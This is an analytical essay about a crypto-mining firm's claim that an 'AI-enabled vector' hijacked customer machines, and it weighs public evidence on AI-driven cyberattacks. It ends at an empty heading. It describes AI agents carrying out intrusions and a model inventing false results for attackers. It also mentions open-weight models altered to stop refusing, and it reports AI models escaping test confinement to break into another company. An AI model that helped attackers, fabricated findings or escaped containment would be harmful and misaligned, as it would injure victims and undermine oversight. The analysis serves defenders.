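On the afternoon of 15 November, Hansen blamed the hijack on a "sophisticated AI-enabled vector". In computer security, a vector is the route an attacker uses to get into a system. Neither Hansen nor Luxor has publicly explained what the AI did. EconoTimes ran the headline "Luxor CEO Describes AI Role in Commander Hashrate Diversion", but the article reports only that Hansen had tied AI to the incident, without describing its role.

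"AI-enabled" could mean at least four things here. The attackers may have asked a chatbot for help with writing or code. A model may have found the flaw in Commander. An AI agent may have done most of the break-in while a person supervised. An agent is a program in which a model picks its next step, carries it out and reads the result. Or the attackers may have got in by manipulating an AI system that Luxor was using.

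### The skill and money each would take

The most modest of these claims is that AI helped with writing or code. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, says that in March 2025 hackers were copying and pasting from chatbots to build malicious software and deceptive emails. This costs little more than a subscription, and both beginners and experts can do it. Cisco Talos, a security research group, examined files that attackers had left behind and found that the attackers' existing skill still mattered a great deal. Novices produced malicious programs with limited abilities and little success, while advanced users built "astonishing" ones.

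The computer scientist Toby Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that many steps of an intrusion resemble ordinary programming. Programmers now use AI routinely, so in this sense most attacks in 2026 are probably AI-enabled, and Hansen's phrase would not help explain how anyone got into Commander.

The word "vector" would fit better if a model had found the flaw. The attackers would not have needed the expertise to find it themselves, though they would still have had to check that it was real. Finding it might have taken minutes of a model's time if it was a careless mistake, or days if it was subtle. Luxor has not said which kind it was. If it was a careless mistake, the attack was hardly sophisticated, and customers could fairly ask why Luxor had not found the flaw in the seven months since it launched Commander.

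An agent that did most of the break-in would mainly have saved the attackers labour. The best-known example is the spying operation in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Klein thought would have taken about ten people without AI. Agents also lower the skill required. In a separate study of attackers who used its models, Anthropic found that they no longer had to be among the most technically sophisticated to work through every stage of an attack. The more of the work AI did, the less sophisticated the attackers themselves had to be, so Hansen's two adjectives are in tension.

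The modest proceeds are consistent with an attack that cost little, but they don't show whether AI kept the cost down. The three payments from OCEAN came to about $15,700. A team of ten would have made $1,570 each, whereas one person with an AI agent could have kept everything except the cost of the model. But one skilled person without AI could also have kept the whole sum, and the attackers presumably hoped to earn more by keeping the machines for longer than a few hours.

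An attack on Luxor's own AI would have needed different skills. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) described how AI assistants with access to a user's files and online services were blurring the line between data and code. A model's instructions and the material it processes are in the same language, so it can treat a stranger's text as an instruction. An attacker might then need little programming skill, only a way to get text to an assistant with valuable permissions.

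Nothing public suggests that this happened at Luxor. Commander's "agent", the program that relays commands at a mining site, is ordinary software, not an AI agent. Hashrate Index calls Intelligent Miner an algorithm, and the algorithm's calculations do not require a model that reads text. Luxor's staff may well use AI assistants, but neither Luxor nor anyone else has connected one to the hijack.

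### Who could know what the AI did

A victim can see what reaches its own systems, but usually not the attackers' computers, where a model might have written code or searched for flaws for weeks beforehand. Luxor can therefore check some claims about AI much more easily than others.

| What the AI did | Evidence that could establish it | Who would probably have it |
|---|---|---|
| Helped with writing or code | Chat transcripts, or tools the attackers left behind | The model's provider, or whoever recovers the attackers' files |
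| Found the flaw | Transcripts or account records of the search | The model's provider, rarely the victim |
| Carried out most of the break-in | Detailed logs of each step, ideally with account records | The victim and the model's provider |
| Was the attackers' way in | The AI system's record of what it read and did | The victim |

Luxor's own evidence starts with Commander's command log. If the log is intact, it should show which accounts issued the new pool settings and when. It would not necessarily show whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent was using those accounts, since all three can send the same command.

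Nor does the size of the hijack help. Redirecting 64,000 machines in an evening may look superhuman, but Commander's bulk commands make such changes easy. Evidence favours AI involvement only if it is more likely with AI than without it:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if AI was involved) / P(evidence if it was not).

Commander makes a fast, large diversion about equally likely whether or not AI was involved, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Anyone who thought AI involvement was as likely as not before hearing of the 64,000 machines should still think so afterwards.

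Logs are more informative when they show how an intruder dealt with surprises. An ordinary script follows steps written in advance, and a person who meets an unexpected error needs time to read and think. An intruder who repeatedly changes course in a sensible way within a second or two is probably an agent. The security company Sysdig drew this distinction in May in *AI agent at the wheel* (2026), which reported an agent that chose its actions in real time after the initial break-in instead of running a prepared sequence. Sysdig called it the first intrusion of this kind that it had captured.

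Material from the attackers' side is even better evidence. Gambit Security, another security company, found unsecured chat transcripts between a small group of hackers and two AI models, Claude and ChatGPT. According to a summary of Dark Reading's report, the group had broken into at least nine Mexican government agencies. Such transcripts can show who proposed each step and who carried it out. Recovered code is weaker evidence, because a person may have used AI to write a tool and then done everything else by hand.

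A model's provider can look up what an account asked for and what the model did. But each provider sees only the use of its own models, and nobody keeps central records for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state-backed group seeking secrecy would probably build its own system instead of using Claude. No AI company has publicly claimed to recognise the Luxor attackers, but for these reasons that is hardly evidence against Hansen.

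In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made a much bolder claim than Luxor's, and it held up. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven an intrusion into its systems "end to end". Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, recounts that OpenAI then revealed the intruders were two of its own models, which had escaped confinement during internal testing. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, also published an analysis of the incident, which WatchGuard's *Skynet Comes Online* discusses alongside OpenAI's. Luxor has so far disclosed much less than Hugging Face did in its first announcement.

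### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's November 2025 report shows that much can remain in dispute even when a model's provider describes an attack at length. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned the accounts it identified.

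According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical work", while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In its shorter summary, the company put the number of human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. Anthropic based the percentage on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, so it is an estimate of how the labour was divided, and a different way of counting would give a different number.

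In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter times in each example go together, and the longer times do too, people supplied 3% to 5% of the working time, well below the 10% to 20% that Anthropic estimated for the whole campaign.

None of these percentages appears to include building the framework, the software that split each attack into tasks and passed them to Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work. People also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work. Claude may have done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work while the group still needed skilled engineers.

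Anthropic also treated speed as proof that Claude was working on its own rather than just answering questions. Its online summary first mentioned thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The lower rate still supports the argument. At two per second, 5,000 requests would take about 42 minutes, while a person typing one every 30 seconds would need about 42 hours.

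This does not make speed good evidence in the Luxor case. Anthropic knew from its records that the attackers were using Claude, and used the speed only to judge how closely people were supervising it. Luxor has published nothing comparable to those records, so speed would have to serve as evidence that a model was involved at all, but a simple script can also send several requests per second.

Many security specialists objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Murray noted that without them potential victims could not tell whether the campaign had targeted them. The researcher Kevin Beaumont found nothing in the report that defenders could act on and said that existing tools could already detect the techniques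 it described. One consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories, among others, but did not want to make them public.

The missing indicators made the report less useful to defenders, but publishing them would not have settled how much Claude did. An indicator such as the address of an attacker's computer can link two break-ins without showing whether a person or a model directed them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked more relevant questions: which tasks AI had sped up, which ones standard tools could have done, and how often people had to step in. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, which would have let outsiders test the percentage.

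Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial but that it was alarming how far the AI had organised them. This is compatible with Beaumont's criticism, since an agent can use well-known techniques to do an unusual amount of work. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Daniel Card goes further and calls Anthropic's report a "marketing stunt". Anthropic does sell AI for cyber defence and recommended it in the same report. But it also admitted, against its commercial interest, that attackers had deceived Claude into helping them and that Claude had then given them false results.

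The criticism weakens the 80 to 90 percent figure much more than the basic claim. Anthropic had direct records of its own model's use and described in some detail what the model had done. Hansen's statement has no such records behind it and gives no comparable detail.

### Chainalysis and its "agentic techniques"

Luxor's case looks more like that of Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency transactions for police forces, banks and exchanges. On 30 October 2026, two weeks before the hijack, Chainalysis (2026) said an outsider had used "offensive agentic techniques" to get into its systems and internal tools. The company also mentioned an "industry-wide rise in AI-driven cyberattacks" in the same notice.

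The wording suggests that an AI agent broke in, but Chainalysis did not say so directly. It placed its own breach next to a general statement about AI and left readers to connect them. Martin (2026) noted in *Chainalysis warns all users hit in cyber breach involving ‘agentic’ techniques* that the company never explained the phrase or explicitly blamed an AI agent. The summary of *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) nevertheless calls the breach an "AI-driven attack". That may be right, but it states as fact something the company only hinted at.

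Chainalysis soon revised another part of its first account. On 30 October it had found no evidence that the intruder had obtained readable passwords or session tokens, which keep users logged in. Five days later it announced that live tokens and password hashes (scrambled passwords) had been exposed for all users. It also said that an attacker had intercepted some customers' passwords on their way to its service. Chainalysis did not say whether one attacker did all of this, so "agentic" may describe only part of the damage.

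The revision shows how little a company may know about its own breach when it first goes public, though it does not show that Chainalysis was wrong about AI. Chainalysis had discovered the intruder earlier in October and had already brought in outside experts when it published its notice. Hansen spoke within a day of the hijack, and what Luxor knew by then about the attackers' methods is not public.

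### Reasons to blame AI and reasons to stay quiet

A company that has lost control of its customers' machines has a reason to describe the attacker as formidable. Customers forgive a failure more easily if ordinary precautions would not have prevented it, and "AI" suggests a new danger that nobody could have prepared for. Luxor could lose a lot of trust if the cause turns out to be a simple mistake.

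Hansen's claim could be true despite this interest, since Luxor would have the same reason to mention AI if its engineers had watched an agent at work. But the claim deserves less weight than Luxor's admission that the attackers used Commander, because that admission hurt the company's reputation. The AI explanation could also embarrass Luxor, for example if a cheap, widely available model found the flaw. The vague phrase "AI-enabled" avoids that risk because it does not specify which model the attackers used or what it did.

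A breached company may also have good reasons to say little. Details of a flaw can help other criminals attack similar products. Attackers who learn what investigators know can destroy evidence or abandon accounts that might identify them. Early findings can be wrong, and a company that publishes them may have to correct them in front of worried customers, as Chainalysis did. Police or lawyers may also ask the company to wait.

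These reasons justify keeping the route into Commander secret, but they are much weaker reasons for not saying what the AI did. Luxor could say, for example, that the attackers used a model to write their code, or that it had found signs of an agent in its logs, without helping anyone repeat the attack. If 15 November was too early to describe the AI's role, it was also too early to present AI as part of the cause.

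Luxor could let outsiders check the claim without publishing everything, either by giving its logs to an independent investigator and releasing only the conclusions, or by sharing indicators privately as Anthropic did. SC Media listed kinds of corroboration for the 2025 campaign that would also help here, including technical indicators, statements from affected organisations and assessments by outside researchers. CoreX and other customers have spoken publicly about the diverted machines, but they saw the new pool settings and could not see what had created the commands.

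### What can be said about Luxor now

Luxor's chief executive attributed the hijack to AI, but Luxor has so far published no evidence for this. No one outside the company can know whether an AI attack hijacked its customers. Calling the attack "sophisticated" needs separate evidence, because the only step the public can see is a change of pool settings, which Commander's customers make routinely.

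Hansen may well be right that AI was involved. AI help with code is so common that it would be surprising if the attackers had used none. It is also quite possible that a model found the flaw or that an agent did most of the work. Attackers were using Claude for both in 2025, with models a year older than those available in November 2026. But these are reasons to think that such an attack could happen to a company like Luxor. They would apply equally to any other software company broken into that weekend, and they do not show what happened at Luxor.

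The promised post-mortem could settle much of this by naming the task the AI performed and explaining how Luxor knows. Until then, a count of attacks carried out by AI should exclude the hijack or list it separately as a victim's claim.

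## The "dark forest" warning and whether AI-enabled attacks are rising

In his posts of 15 November, Hansen also warned that companies now live in an "AI-powered dark forest", a claim that does not depend on how the attackers got into Commander. Evidence from autumn 2026 partly supports it. Reported attacks rose, steeply in some places, and government agencies found that attackers had used AI tools in a growing number of them. But the best counts of attacks do not record whether the attackers used AI, and the agencies that identified AI use published almost no counts.

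### The dark forest in Liu Cixin's novel

*The Dark Forest* (2008) is the second novel in a science-fiction trilogy by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. It proposes an answer to the old puzzle of why, in a universe with so many stars, nobody has heard from another civilisation. Early in the book, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie gives a younger scholar, Luo Ji, two axioms: every civilisation's first need is to survive, and civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. She then mentions two more ideas and leaves Luo to work out what follows.

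One of these ideas is the chain of suspicion. Two civilisations many light years apart cannot discover each other's intentions. Even if both are peaceful, neither knows whether the other trusts it, so each has to allow for an attack made out of fear. The other idea is the technological explosion. A primitive civilisation may overtake its neighbours within a few centuries, a very short time in the life of a star, so even a weak neighbour could become a threat.

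Luo concludes that a civilisation that discovers another should destroy it at once, and that every civilisation should hide. He compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters. Each moves as quietly as possible, because the others will shoot any hunter they notice.

The conclusion does not follow from the two axioms alone. The argument works in the novel because distances are enormous, an attack takes little effort, and victims have no authority to appeal to. Civilisations that could communicate easily and check each other's promises could break the chain of suspicion, and shooting first would be dangerous too if a shot always revealed where it came from.

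### The dark forest on Ethereum

Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos applied the image of a dark forest to cryptocurrency in their essay *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (2020). Ethereum is a blockchain that records payments and runs small programs. A new transaction waits in a public queue, called the mempool, until somebody adds it to a block. Bots watch this queue for profitable transactions. When a bot finds one, it submits a copy that pays its own operator and offers a higher fee so that the copy is processed first.

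Robinson had learned of about $12,000 in tokens that somebody had sent to the wrong place. Anyone who worked out the right command could withdraw them, and Robinson wanted to return them to their owner. Because sending the command would show it to the bots, he and several engineers tried to disguise it by splitting the rescue into two transactions, but a bot took the tokens anyway.

In this version, the danger is being seen at the wrong moment. The tokens had sat in public view without anyone taking them, but the attempt to save them attracted the bot. A month later, the security researcher known as samczsun described a successful rescue in *Escaping the Dark Forest*. The rescuers moved about $9.6 million out of a flawed program with the help of a mining pool, which put their transactions into a block without first showing them in the public queue.

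### How well the image fits a company like Luxor

Hansen's use of the phrase is closer to the essay's than to the novel's. Liu's hunters shoot because they fear one another, but the November attackers had no reason to fear Luxor and, like the Ethereum bots, saw something they could take. They did stay hidden like Liu's hunters, and nobody had publicly identified them three weeks after the hijack.

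The two remedies in the story fit much less well. A company that sells a web service cannot hide, because customers must be able to find it and log in. Luxor also advertises Commander, publishes its manuals and announces how many machines run its firmware. It can hide only the parts of its systems that customers don't need, such as staff-only pages. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as shrinking what an organisation exposes to the internet.

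Striking first is not an option for Luxor either, because a company that broke into a suspected attacker's computers would probably be committing a crime and could easily hit the wrong target. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists internet addresses that attackers have used, but cautions that a harmless service may later receive the same address. A company that attacked an address from last month's list might damage a stranger's business.

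Liu's civilisations also face their enemies alone, and one that revealed itself would be destroyed. A hacked company can warn others, get a patch from a software supplier and call the police. CoreX, for example, raised a public alarm on the night of the hijack.

Exposure is not fatal either. Luxor has offered services on the internet since 2017, and the November payments imply that the hijack cost machine owners about $42,000 in mining income. "Dark forest" is a reasonable description of attackers whom a company cannot see or count, but a misleading guide to what the company should do.

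### Four claims in Hansen's posts

The metaphor is less important than the factual claims that came with it. Hansen's posts make at least four:

- AI-enabled attacks are flooding substantial businesses, above all in crypto.
- The pace of these attacks is rising as models improve.
- Abliterated models probe every exposed system without pause.
- Attackers widen even a small opening almost at once.

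An abliterated model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

Each claim could be true without the others. For example, attacks could become more frequent without becoming faster, and attackers could use AI heavily without abliterating a model. "Flooding" is also ambiguous, since it could mean attempted attacks or successful ones. A company may receive thousands of attempts a day and never suffer a break-in, and almost all published figures count break-ins.

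### Japan's fivefold jump in October

The most detailed public count is *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. It covers personal data leaks that businesses reported after somebody gained unauthorised access to their systems. The daily rates below are calculated from the monthly totals.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting more than 100,000 people |
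|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 10 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 17 |
| October (first 16 days) | 830 | 51.9 | 45 |

Reports of personal data leaks in Japan almost doubled between April and September, and then the daily rate jumped fivefold in October. There were 2,094 reports from April to mid-October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Leaks affecting more than 100,000 people made up 5.6% of reports in September and 5.4% in October, so a wave of trivial cases cannot explain the jump.

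However, one breach can produce several reports, because the commission notes that a contractor and its client may both report the same incident. The first 16 days of October brought 830 reports, compared with about 160 at September's rate. If attackers broke into one supplier that held data for several hundred businesses, those businesses' reports could account for much of the difference. No public evidence shows that this happened, but a single large cause would explain such a sudden jump better than a gradual improvement in AI models would.

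The figures are also preliminary, and the commission sorts them by the month in which it received the report. Some of the break-ins may have happened earlier. Three things have to happen before a case enters the table, so roughly

reports = attempted attacks × fraction that succeed × fraction that victims discover and report.

If each of these rose by 71%, reports would increase fivefold. AI could plausibly raise the first two. News of other companies' breaches could raise the third by making managers check their own systems.

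The table does not record what tools the attackers used, but *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the website Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* refers more cautiously to concerns about the "possible use" of AI developed in China. It also cites experts who blame slow decisions inside Japanese organisations for the spread of the damage. AI is a plausible contributor to the October breaches in Japan, but the count is evidence only that more breaches were reported, not of what caused them.

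### What security companies counted

The rise extended beyond Japan. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to cyberattacks, supply technology or sell insurance. Most reported large increases in October, many of them between 30% and 100%. Kroll's incident responders recorded a 72% increase from a year earlier, LevelBlue's 60% and Booz Allen Hamilton's 27%. Cisco's October total was more than double its average for 2026.

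Some of the most striking numbers in the survey are counts of requests for help, which are a poor measure of break-ins. GuidePoint Security had five times as many calls from regular customers for its response teams, and the cloud security company Wiz had three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches, some of which may not have been real. Overloaded companies also inflate one another's figures, because victims they turn away call other companies. If every victim had to call three companies before finding help, requests would triple with no increase in attacks.

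The shortage was severe. Guy Segal, chief executive of the Israeli company Sygnia, said it turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the whole first half of the year. He also described a criminal gang that was too busy to collect a ransom its victim had agreed to pay. The gang evidently still needed people for part of its business, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI does all the work.

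Sophos and Huntress reported about as many incidents in October as a year before. Rapid7 reported 41% more, but the number of severe ones stayed level. These reports deserve some extra weight, because a company that sells protection has little to gain by saying that attacks are not getting worse. They also suggest that much of the growth was in minor break-ins, although the equally rapid growth of large leaks in Japan is evidence against this.

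Even at Sophos, though, billable hours rose by 23%. If most of those hours went to incidents, the average case took almost a quarter more work. Attackers may have done more damage before anyone noticed, or victims may have asked for more thorough investigations.

The survey's headline links the surge to AI, and Reuters cites experts who attribute it to freely available agents. The percentages are good evidence that October was unusually busy for most of these companies, but they do not distinguish attacks that used AI from attacks that did not. The role of AI is the experts' judgement, which may well be right but is much harder for outsiders to check.

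### What government agencies found about AI

British officials were slower than the security companies to report a rise. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but on 22 September Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, experts still had not seen such a rise in the exploitation of software flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

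These apparently contradictory statements may concern different things. If criminals carry out 100 attacks a month and the number using AI rises from 10 to 40, AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled while the total has not changed. Investigations also take time, so the NCSC may have learned only in November how attackers had worked in September.

The NCSC officials based their statement on reports from organisations in several sectors. They attributed the incidents to "agentic offensive frameworks", software designed for authorised security testing that lets an AI model carry out the steps of a break-in. That description is much more specific than Hansen's "AI-enabled vector". But neither *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) nor *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) gives a figure for the rise, so "marked"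 could mean a 50% increase or a tenfold one.

The same officials were firm that neither the methods nor the weaknesses were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. They said AI had made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. It can take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

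They also found that the attacks were noisy. An agent that tries everything sends a lot of traffic, which defenders can detect, so for now these attackers are unlike Liu's silent hunters. The NCSC expects that later tools may be quieter.

On 5 December the FBI warned that criminals had been running AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October, with government and law enforcement among the targets. (The notice calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term that comes from an executive order of the Trump administration, as Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains. It does not mean that the attackers had anything beyond the AI models that other people use.)

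Based on victims' reports and its own investigations, the FBI described traces that point to an agent, such as quick changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords. One framework, Artex, may leave its name in the records, although attackers can remove or fake it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes, however, that the FBI did not say how many incidents there were and that people still choose the targets.

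CISA has not published a total either, as far as the reporting shows. Skinner quotes the agency as saying it has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure. Some governments have also linked individual attacks to AI. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, mentions the British prime minister's statement about an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and a similar one from Canada about its digital infrastructure. These cases confirm that the attacks reach large organisations, but they cannot show how fast the total is growing.

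People can also blame AI for disruption that has other causes. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of November's widespread technology outages in the US to technical faults. According to Johnson, some of the outages appear to have come from the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. In those cases, AI contributed through defenders' use of it.

### Better models or better tools?

Hansen said that the pace rises as models improve, but the timing points at least as strongly to free software built around existing models. ThreatRoundup, summarising a report by The Hacker News, says Artex came out in July and attackers were abusing it by August. The NCSC saw a marked rise from September and named Artex as the framework attracting the most attention.

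Artex also provides one of the few figures on the spread of AI tools. Between 1 June and 24 November, scans found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after 8 October, when the code-sharing site GitHub removed the program. This is not a count of attacks, because some panels belonged to researchers or to companies testing their own defences, and one panel could run many attacks or none. The figures do show that use of the tool was growing quickly during the period in question, and that its removal from GitHub did not stop the growth.

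The models inside these tools do not have to be new. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told Johnson that his company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. Some used older open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The surrounding software, which records what the model has learned and determines when it should ask a person, made up for the models' age.

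If better models drove the rise in attacks, each new release should bring more. If the spread of free tools drove it, the rise could slow once most criminals have one, but it could also continue for a while even if nobody released another model. Both probably contributed, since last year's open-weight models were better than earlier ones.

There is good evidence that models are becoming better at hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in this ability. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. The model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear whether the model brought much practical gain in finding flaws.

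On the earlier trend, the best models would have reached the same level seven months after April, in November, at about the time of the hijack, and open-weight models somewhat later. However, Epoch AI assessed this model's abilities and did not measure criminal activity. Anthropic had also given the model only to selected organisations, so its abilities do not obviously explain a rise in attacks that used cheap open-weight models.

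The newest results continue the trend. On 1 December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to reconsider their risk because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies reports that the test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find a weakness its designers had not intended. That is closer to real hacking than an exercise with a known solution. But this result came after the October surge, so it cannot explain the surge.

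The NCSC had predicted a version of this surge, judging it almost certain that by 2027 AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. More known flaws make such attacks easier. Martin reported from the NCSC's annual review that the Linux project alone patched over a thousand flaws in October, but a fix helps only those who install it. Part of the rise may therefore come from defenders' use of AI, which is uncovering flaws faster than many organisations can repair them.

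European governments took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. This well-known case does not explain Japan's figures, because the Japanese count had ended five days earlier.

### Abliterated models and constant probing

The evidence for Hansen's claim about abliterated models is much weaker. The NCSC officials wrote about "cheap, capable open models" and illegal resellers of access to commercial models. Loui described older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome. Attackers who can get what they want from an ordinary model or a stolen account have less need for an altered one.

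Some attackers surely use abliterated models, since these are easy to obtain and do not refuse. But a victim could hardly tell whether an attacker had used one, because an ordinary model that someone has deceived can send the same request. Hansen has not said how he could know which kind was used.

The phrase "every exposed system" also goes further than the official descriptions. According to Johnson's account of the NCSC post, the tools try all of *a target's* internet-facing systems in quick succession. They search one organisation thoroughly, and a person has usually chosen that organisation first. Searching everybody is becoming more affordable, and Johnson writes that money and resources no longer meaningfully limit attackers' choice of targets. He gives no figure for how many organisations they actually search.

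Attackers do probe systems constantly, but they did so long before AI agents existed. In 2007 Michel Cukier of the University of Maryland reported that attackers had tried to get into a group of test computers every 39 seconds on average. They used simple programs that guessed common passwords. So a company that finds its systems under attack all day in 2026 learns little about the role of AI from that alone.

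### How quickly a small opening grows

Hansen's claim that attackers widen a small opening almost at once has better support. The FBI describes AI-enabled attacks that rapidly combine several minor configuration mistakes, none of which would have looked urgent by itself, to gain administrator privileges. Companies usually fix the flaws with the highest severity rating first, so the minor ones can stay open for a long time.

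Loui gave the example of an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it where to look. After 90 minutes the agent had found a flaw and exploited it. A skilled person could perhaps have done this as quickly on a good day, but this attacker did not need to be skilled or to supervise the agent.

"Almost at once" is still a little strong for an hour and a half, and analysts tend to tell conference audiences about the attacks that worked. A fair test would compare how long it took to get from first access to full control in many break-ins, with and without AI. Neither the NCSC nor the FBI has published such a comparison. Their agreement that AI-enabled attacks are faster is still substantial evidence, because both agencies deal with many victims and neither sells a product.

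An attacker's speed also matters only if the target has a weakness to exploit. The NCSC judged that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of these attacks, so most victims had neglected at least one. Hansen's image of a dark forest, in which any company might fall at any moment, does not account for this. A business that installs updates promptly and revokes old passwords is in much less danger than one that does not, even if the same agents probe both.

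### Are crypto companies the main victims?

Crypto companies are attractive targets because a thief can move stolen coins across borders in minutes and no bank can reverse the payment. The autumn's largest reported theft was from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which lost $6 billion on 29 October, according to Claims Journal. The same day, another cryptocurrency company was among the victims that asked Sygnia for help. Chainalysis announced its own breach on 30 October, and the Luxor hijack followed two weeks later.

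Four cases in under three weeks could be a coincidence, and they do not show that crypto is affected more than other industries. The Japanese companies that disclosed possible leaks in late October included a life insurer, a video-game publisher, an airline and a restaurant chain. The FBI's warning focuses on government and law enforcement. A mining company's chief executive is likely to hear about attacks on other crypto businesses first, which would make the industry look like the main target even if it were not.

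None of the counts settles the matter. The Reuters survey's published results don't break down victims by industry, and Japan's table leaves out financial companies, probably including cryptocurrency exchanges. The claim of being "flooded" is also hard to test with breach reports. Japan has several million businesses, and its regulator received only 830 reports in the first half of October. Far more businesses may have fought off an attack, but nobody has published a count.

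### Which claims stand

Hansen was right that the pace was rising. Reported attacks had increased sharply by October, according to the Japanese figures and most of the surveyed security companies, and two governments' agencies independently found AI tools in use in the same months. AI very likely caused part of the increase, but how large a part is unknown. Cheap tools built around older models explain the timing better than the latest models do.

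The claim that attackers quickly exploit small openings is also accurate, though most of those openings were avoidable. The victims certainly include substantial businesses, but "above all in crypto" is a guess from a few prominent cases. The claim that abliterated models are testing every system on the internet has the least evidence behind it. Attackers may be close to being able to do this, but no agency or security company has shown that they are doing it.

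## Whether companies need AI of their own to defend themselves

In the same posts, Hansen said Luxor had paused most work on new features and bought its own GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The company would use them to run unrestricted open-weight models for security work. Hansen urged similar services to do the same and called this "your only defense".

The advice is sound except for the claim that a company's own AI is its only defence. AI has become very good at finding flaws, and a company that sells software should search its own code before criminals do. But it can often use a commercial model for this, and several cheap safeguards would limit an unauthorised pool change even if nobody found the flaw that allowed it.

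### The case for running your own model

An attacker's agent can search for flaws all night, whereas people who review code get tired and have other work. Roughly 50 organisations received Claude Mythos Preview in April and, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. If experts missed that many in a browser more than 20 years old, a model could probably find some in a product as new as Commander.

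Hansen wanted unrestricted models because ordinary ones sometimes refuse legitimate work. An engineer may have to reproduce an attack on a test system to check that a fix works, and a criminal could send a model the same request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user asking for a working demonstration of a published flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. For defenders OpenAI has vetted, the same model writes the demonstration but refuses to try it on a live server. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialists, will do that.

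A company that runs AI on its own GPUs also keeps its source code in-house and does not need a supplier's permission. Anthropic normally requires vetted defenders to let it retain their data, and it can narrow or withdraw their access at any time, so a company could lose its model while its engineers are dealing with a break-in.

### What vetted defenders can get

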